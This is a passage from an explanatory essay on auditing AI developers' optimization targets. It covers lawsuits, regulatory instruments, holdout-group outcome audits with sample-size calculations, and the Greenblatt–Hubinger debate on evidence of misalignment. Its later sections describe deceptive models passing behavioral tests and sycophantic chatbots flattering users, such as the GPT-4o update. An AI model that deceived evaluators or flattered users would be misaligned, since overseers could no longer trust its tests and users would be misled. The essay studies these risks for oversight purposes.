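The FTC can act more directly if a company makes a false claim, because US law prohibits deceptive business practices. For example, OpenAI states that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. If the FTC suspected this was untrue, it could demand the relevant records and take the company to court. A voluntary promise can therefore give a regulator a reason to examine what a company optimizes for even where no law requires the company to disclose it, though a vague promise is harder to enforce.

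Lawsuits have exposed internal targets. During discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, plaintiffs can obtain emails and plans that a company would never publish. In early 2026, a young woman's case against Meta and YouTube went to trial in Los Angeles. She argued that the companies had designed addictive products that harmed her as a child. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told Congress that the company did not give its teams the goal of maximizing the time users spent on its products.

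Reuters reported that her lawyer showed the jury emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set goals of increasing time spent by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg replied that Meta used to have such goals but had changed its approach. The lawyer also produced a 2022 document with milestones for Instagram, with average daily use rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg described these figures as a way for managers to check the company's performance, not as goals.

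The emails are strong evidence of what Meta wanted a decade earlier. The later document is weaker evidence, because a company can forecast a number without rewarding anyone for raising it. To settle this, an auditor would need to know whether the milestones affected bonuses or launch decisions. Even so, the public learned more about Meta's internal targets from these documents than it could have learned by testing Instagram.

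In March 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded the plaintiff $6 million. The verdict concerned the design of the products and the harm to one person. The jury did not have to decide what either company was optimizing for, so the documents are better evidence of that than the verdict.

Similar documents could emerge from lawsuits about chatbots. 段 and colleagues describe a Florida case against Character.AI, in which the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. At an early stage, a federal court declined to accept this argument and allowed claims about the app's design to proceed as product liability claims. But discovery serves the parties to a lawsuit, and the public may never see what it produces if they settle. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could make its internal records public.

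The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Their access would not depend on anyone suing. If the final law gave them the authority, they could in principle attend launch reviews and compare them with the training records. As of December 4, the bill was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

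### An inventory of 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu compared what governments ask companies to show with what independent evaluators can check. Their inventory lists 21 instruments, including laws, guidelines, a vetoed bill and companies' own safety frameworks. For each one, they estimated two levels of access:

- **A** is the level that the instrument's accepted evidence assumes.
- **V** is the level that outside evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025.

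If A is higher than V, there is an "audit gap". An instrument is green if V is at least as high as A, amber if special arrangements for access could close the gap, and red if evaluators don't yet have the necessary access or tools at scale. The inventory has 3 red instruments, 16 amber ones, one that is part green and part amber, and one with no color. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that no instrument fully matches its claims to the access available.

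Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests and questions for companies that use AI, is the partly green one. It does well because many of its claims are narrow. Evaluators can check from outputs alone whether a system meets a stated limit on bias or keeps working when inputs change in specified ways. Behavioral evaluations are often adequate for such claims, but according to Seth and Sankarapu, they can't show that a model has no hidden objective.

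The colors in Seth and Sankarapu's table are less reliable than their general argument. Article 55 of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, have the same access code, but the first is amber and the second is red. Nine instruments assume only behavioral access, which every evaluator has, so by the stated rule they should be green, but eight are amber and AI Verify is only partly green. The colors seem to reflect how hard a claim is to prove as well as the access it requires. Seth and Sankarapu also refer to four red instruments when their table shows three, apparently because they counted a vetoed California bill twice.

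The paper checks only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text and relies on secondary sources for the rest. It says that SB 53, one of those four, has no civil penalties, but the law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The paper acknowledges that its coding involves judgment, and it reports a test in which changing several disputed amber ratings did not alter the main conclusion.

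The inventory has a more basic limitation for auditing developers' objectives, because the "hidden objectives" that concern Seth and Sankarapu are the model's. Their list doesn't include the DSA, and its entries for the EU AI Act don't cover the duty to document what a model is designed to optimize for. They recommend giving evaluators access to models' internal activity and comparing models before and after safety training. These methods could reveal more about what a model has learned, but not why the company released it.

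## Would measuring what happens to users be enough?

A regulator could measure how a developer's users fare instead of asking what the developer optimizes for. In an outcome audit, independent researchers measure what happens to people after a company releases a system.

There is a strong case for measuring what happens to users instead of auditing the objective. A system's behavior affects people whatever its developer wanted. A student who fails an exam is no better off because the homework company meant well. Intentions are also hard to prove, as the dispute over Instagram's milestones for daily use showed. A well-meant target can still do harm. The health algorithm's target, medical spending, might have looked sensible to a reviewer who had no data on patients' illnesses.

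Outcome measures can also detect harm that a company's rules don't cover. Lubin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Harm Abatement*, propose that courts order such measurements when they settle cases against social media companies. Facebook had reported that 0.08% of content views broke its rules on bullying and harassment, while 11% of 13- to 15-year-olds in a survey said someone had bullied them in the past seven days. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of views and the second a share of people. A teenager who sees 1,000 items a week would see 0.8 violating ones on average. But a parent who saw only the first figure would badly underestimate how many children had been bullied.

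### How a holdout group works

The main tool is a holdout group, a random set of users who don't receive a company's changes to its product. Suppose in September the homework company keeps 5% of its students on the current version and gives everyone else each new release. The following June, outside researchers give both groups the same mathematics test, without the helper, and the same questionnaires on well-being and dependence. Since chance decided who was in which group, a difference too large to be luck probably comes from the releases. The researchers also check that the company assigned students at random, moved nobody between groups and reported every outcome it had agreed to measure.

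The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that social media platforms continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. The institute argues that publication would change companies' incentives, because a company that made its product worse would have to publish results showing that users in the holdout were more satisfied. The argument depends on measuring the right thing, since people can be satisfied with a product that teaches them nothing.

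The length of the measurement matters because an early result can reverse. *Early Detection of Long Term Evaluation Criteria in Online Controlled Experiments* (2019) describes a test at the technology company Perion, which added display ads to a search page for about 98,000 people. After 14 days, revenue per user was 2.2% higher than in a similar group without the ads. After 90 days it was 2.0% lower, because more of the people who saw the ads had stopped using the page.

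Facebook has run a much longer holdout. Since 2013 it has shown no ads to a random 0.5% of its users, who don't know they are in an experiment. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this group in 2022 to survey 53,166 people in 13 countries, offering them real money to give up Facebook for a month. The typical price people wanted was $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, so the ads changed behavior even though the survey detected no loss of value. The survey could reliably detect only a difference of $3.18 or more, about 10% of what people thought Facebook was worth, so a smaller loss is possible.

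This study shows that a company can maintain a holdout for years and let researchers survey the users in it, although several of the researchers worked at Meta. But it was about ads and did not measure well-being or compare two ranking objectives.

### Has anyone done this with a chatbot?

No company or regulator appears to have published a year-long holdout for a chatbot. Among companies, OpenAI came closest in its work with MIT, which included the four-week trial described earlier. In the other half, according to eWeek's *Feeling Addicted to ChatGPT?*, researchers analyzed nearly 40 million interactions and surveyed users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) reports that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. An average over all users would therefore be a poor measure of what happens to the people most likely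 to become attached.

Among governments, the UK AI Security Institute came closest, by working with Oxford researchers on the four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots. Average emotional and social health did not differ between the versions. But Kirk and colleagues tracked each person's ratings and found that 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they interpret as a sign of dependence. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. The pattern is a trend in questionnaire answers, not a diagnosis, but an audit that reported only average well-being would have missed it.

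Outsiders can run some trials without a company's help. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and the longer break left people slightly less lonely. Such a trial compares having an assistant with having none, so it can't show whether a different version would have been better for the same people. Researchers usually need the company to assign users to different versions of a commercial chatbot. Without the company's help, they also have to ask users to donate their data, because only the user and the company can see a chat (Belli, 2026, *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*).

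### Finding a harm that affects 2% of users

An outcome audit needs enough people to distinguish a real effect from chance. Twitter's *Bucket size estimation for A/B experiments* explains the usual convention, which accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

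where d is the average effect in standard deviations.

Suppose a chatbot lowers well-being by 0.2 standard deviations among the 2% of its users who are vulnerable and has no effect on anyone else. Ibrahim and colleagues found a drop of about 0.2 standard deviations in social satisfaction after people used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks. If the auditor could limit the study to vulnerable users, d would be 0.2 and each group would need about 393 people. Across all users, the average effect is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, so each group would need about 981,000 people.

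The sample needed is 2,500 times larger because the effect is 50 times smaller and sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. DoorDash, the delivery company, describes the same problem in tests of a new checkout page that only some customers can see. A large chatbot company has enough users, but it would have to persuade almost two million of them to fill in a questionnaire. With a sample the size of the Facebook survey, the smallest average effect an auditor could reliably detect is about 0.028 standard deviations, seven times the effect they would need to detect here.

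Even two million answers might mislead. If the same chatbot raised everyone else's well-being by just 0.01 standard deviations, the average effect would be

0.98 × 0.01 − 0.02 × 0.2 = +0.0058

A bigger sample would then make the auditor more confident that the chatbot was good for people, which would be true on average but not for the vulnerable group.

An auditor can address this by studying the vulnerable users separately. *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) describes the common practice of analyzing only the users whom a change could have affected. An auditor could give about 20,000 people per group a short screening questionnaire and follow the 2% who seem vulnerable. If only half of those people really were vulnerable, the effect among them would halve, and the auditor would need to follow about 1,570 per group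 instead of 393. The auditor has to screen people before the experiment, because the chatbot might change who seems vulnerable later. The people in most trouble may also stop answering, so the auditor would have to check whether more of them dropped out of one group.

Better Feeds asks platforms to measure and publish harm to at-risk groups, which would help if somebody has already identified the right groups.

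### What a holdout can miss or misattribute

Like the feed experiments, a holdout can miss effects that spread through a whole population. If most of a class has a helper that writes complete solutions, the teacher may set harder homework, and students in the holdout have to do it too. Both groups suffer, so comparing them shows no difference. Felton (2026) argues in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that most social media trials have this limitation because one person quits while their friends carry on. He recommends assigning whole groups, such as schools, and suggests the same for widespread access to generative AI. This would capture changes within a school but not in the wider culture.

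Felton also distinguishes quitting from joining. Someone who has used a product for two years may have formed habits that three weeks without it won't undo. A holdout drawn from existing users has a similar weakness, because it can't measure harm the product did before the experiment began.

Even a clear difference may be hard to explain. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls long-term holdouts the gold standard but notes that one group often receives a series of updates, making it hard to isolate the effect of any one. A year of releases might make the homework helper better at mathematics and also more likely to discourage students from leaving. Its users could learn more than the holdout group and still learn less than they would have from an equally capable helper chosen for a different purpose. To measure the effect of the target, the company would have to maintain two lines of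 releases from the same starting point, one chosen by finished assignments and the other by return visits. That costs more than freezing an old version, and the paper reports that expense already leads companies to reserve long experiments for their most significant changes.

A company can also game an outcome audit without falsifying anything. It could compare its new chatbot with an unusually poor old one, or select versions that raise scores on the auditor's questionnaire. People felt better right after talking to a sycophantic chatbot, so chatbots that flatter users would score higher on a questionnaire that measures mood at the end of a conversation. An exam that students take without the chatbot would be harder to game.

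### Does evidence have to come from behavior?

A holdout can't measure a harm before it happens, which is a serious problem if the harm would be irreversible. So researchers who worry about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, look for earlier evidence, though they disagree about what kind is most useful.

In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt considers what would persuade a company to take costly action, such as withdrawing a model. Suppose a tool that reads a model's internal activity indicates that a proposed action would have terrible consequences and is probably no accident, but people can't see what is wrong with the action even after an explanation. Greenblatt expects decision-makers would not act on the tool's finding, even if the tool had strong scientific support.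 They would need to see the model do something they could recognize as bad, and even that might not be enough.

He still sees uses for internal evidence. It could lead investigators to an input on which the model behaves badly, although they would have to avoid searching so hard that they would find such an input for any model. It could also support one interpretation of a suspicious act, or trigger a commitment the company had made in advance.

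In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger (2023) argues that behavioral tests are useful for measuring what a model can do but less reliable for testing its goals. A capable deceptive model could behave well during such a test, and he thinks detecting the deception might be harder than training a model that doesn't deceive. If regulators treated these tests as proof of safety, companies would have little reason to do more difficult safety work. Hubinger proposes keeping behavioral tests but also evaluating how well the developer understands what kind of model it produced and why, with stricter requirements for more capable models.

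Hubinger acknowledges that nobody knows how to test this understanding. A developer could predict a model's behavior without understanding the model, by training a similar one and watching what it does. Exercises like the one with four teams at Anthropic evaluate investigators' tools more than anyone's understanding of a particular model. In later comments, Hubinger suggests requiring developers to explain each failure after it occurs, or to fix a failure only by removing training data. OpenAI could test its account of the GPT-4o update in a similar way. If the new reward for users' ratings caused the flattery, retraining without that reward should remove most of it.

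Much of the apparent disagreement between Greenblatt and Hubinger comes from asking different questions. Greenblatt asks how to convince people that a model is dangerous, which one shocking act may do, while Hubinger asks how to establish that a model is safe, which may take more than a long record of good behavior. Their positions conflict when a model has passed every behavioral test but its developer can't explain why it behaves well. Hubinger's standard would count against releasing the model, while Greenblatt's argument suggests that decision-makers would be reluctant to hold it back without seeing bad behavior. A rule adopted in advance could reduce this conflict by requiring the developer to show that it understands why the model behaves well, so that nobody would have to prove the model was dangerous.

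Neither argument settles whether to audit a company's optimization target. A developer might know that it had built a chatbot to keep people coming back. Greenblatt's doubts are about evidence that only specialists can interpret, but anyone can understand a document stating that Facebook counted an angry reaction as five likes.

### Using the methods together

| Method | Speed | Cost | How a developer might game it | What it can prove |
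|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral evaluation | Hours to weeks | Usually the lowest | Train on cases close to the test | The outputs met the criterion on the tested inputs |
| Outcome audit | A year or more for slow harms | Low if the company already runs experiments, but high if it must survey millions | Choose a weak comparison or optimize for the questionnaire | The releases changed a measured outcome for the people studied |
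| Objective audit | Months | $1 million or more with training logs and interviews | Keep the real reasons out of the records | What training rewarded and, less certainly, why a version won |
| Test of the developer's understanding | Unknown | Unknown | Invent a plausible explanation afterwards | Nothing yet, because no accepted test exists |

An outcome audit is the only one of these that directly measures whether people were better or worse off, but it is too slow to protect the first users. A 12-month holdout that began with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have produced results about a year after OpenAI withdrew the update. Better Feeds, from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends that platforms publish the weights in their ranking systems and the metrics they use to judge product teams, in addition to measuring outcomes.

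Knowing the target makes an outcome audit more efficient. An auditor who knows nothing about the homework company might test 20 outcomes, from sleep to self-esteem. If the helper affected none of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The standard correction divides the 5% risk among the 20 tests, which raises the number of vulnerable students needed per group from 393 to about 750. If the auditor learned from records that the company selected for return visits, they could focus on unaided exam results and difficulty logging off, and study students who already struggled to stop.

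Measuring what happens to users would show whether the developer's target had mattered. If students did equally well with a homework helper selected for how often they return and one selected for how many assignments they finish, their parents would have little reason to object to the first company's target, at least until the company released a new version.
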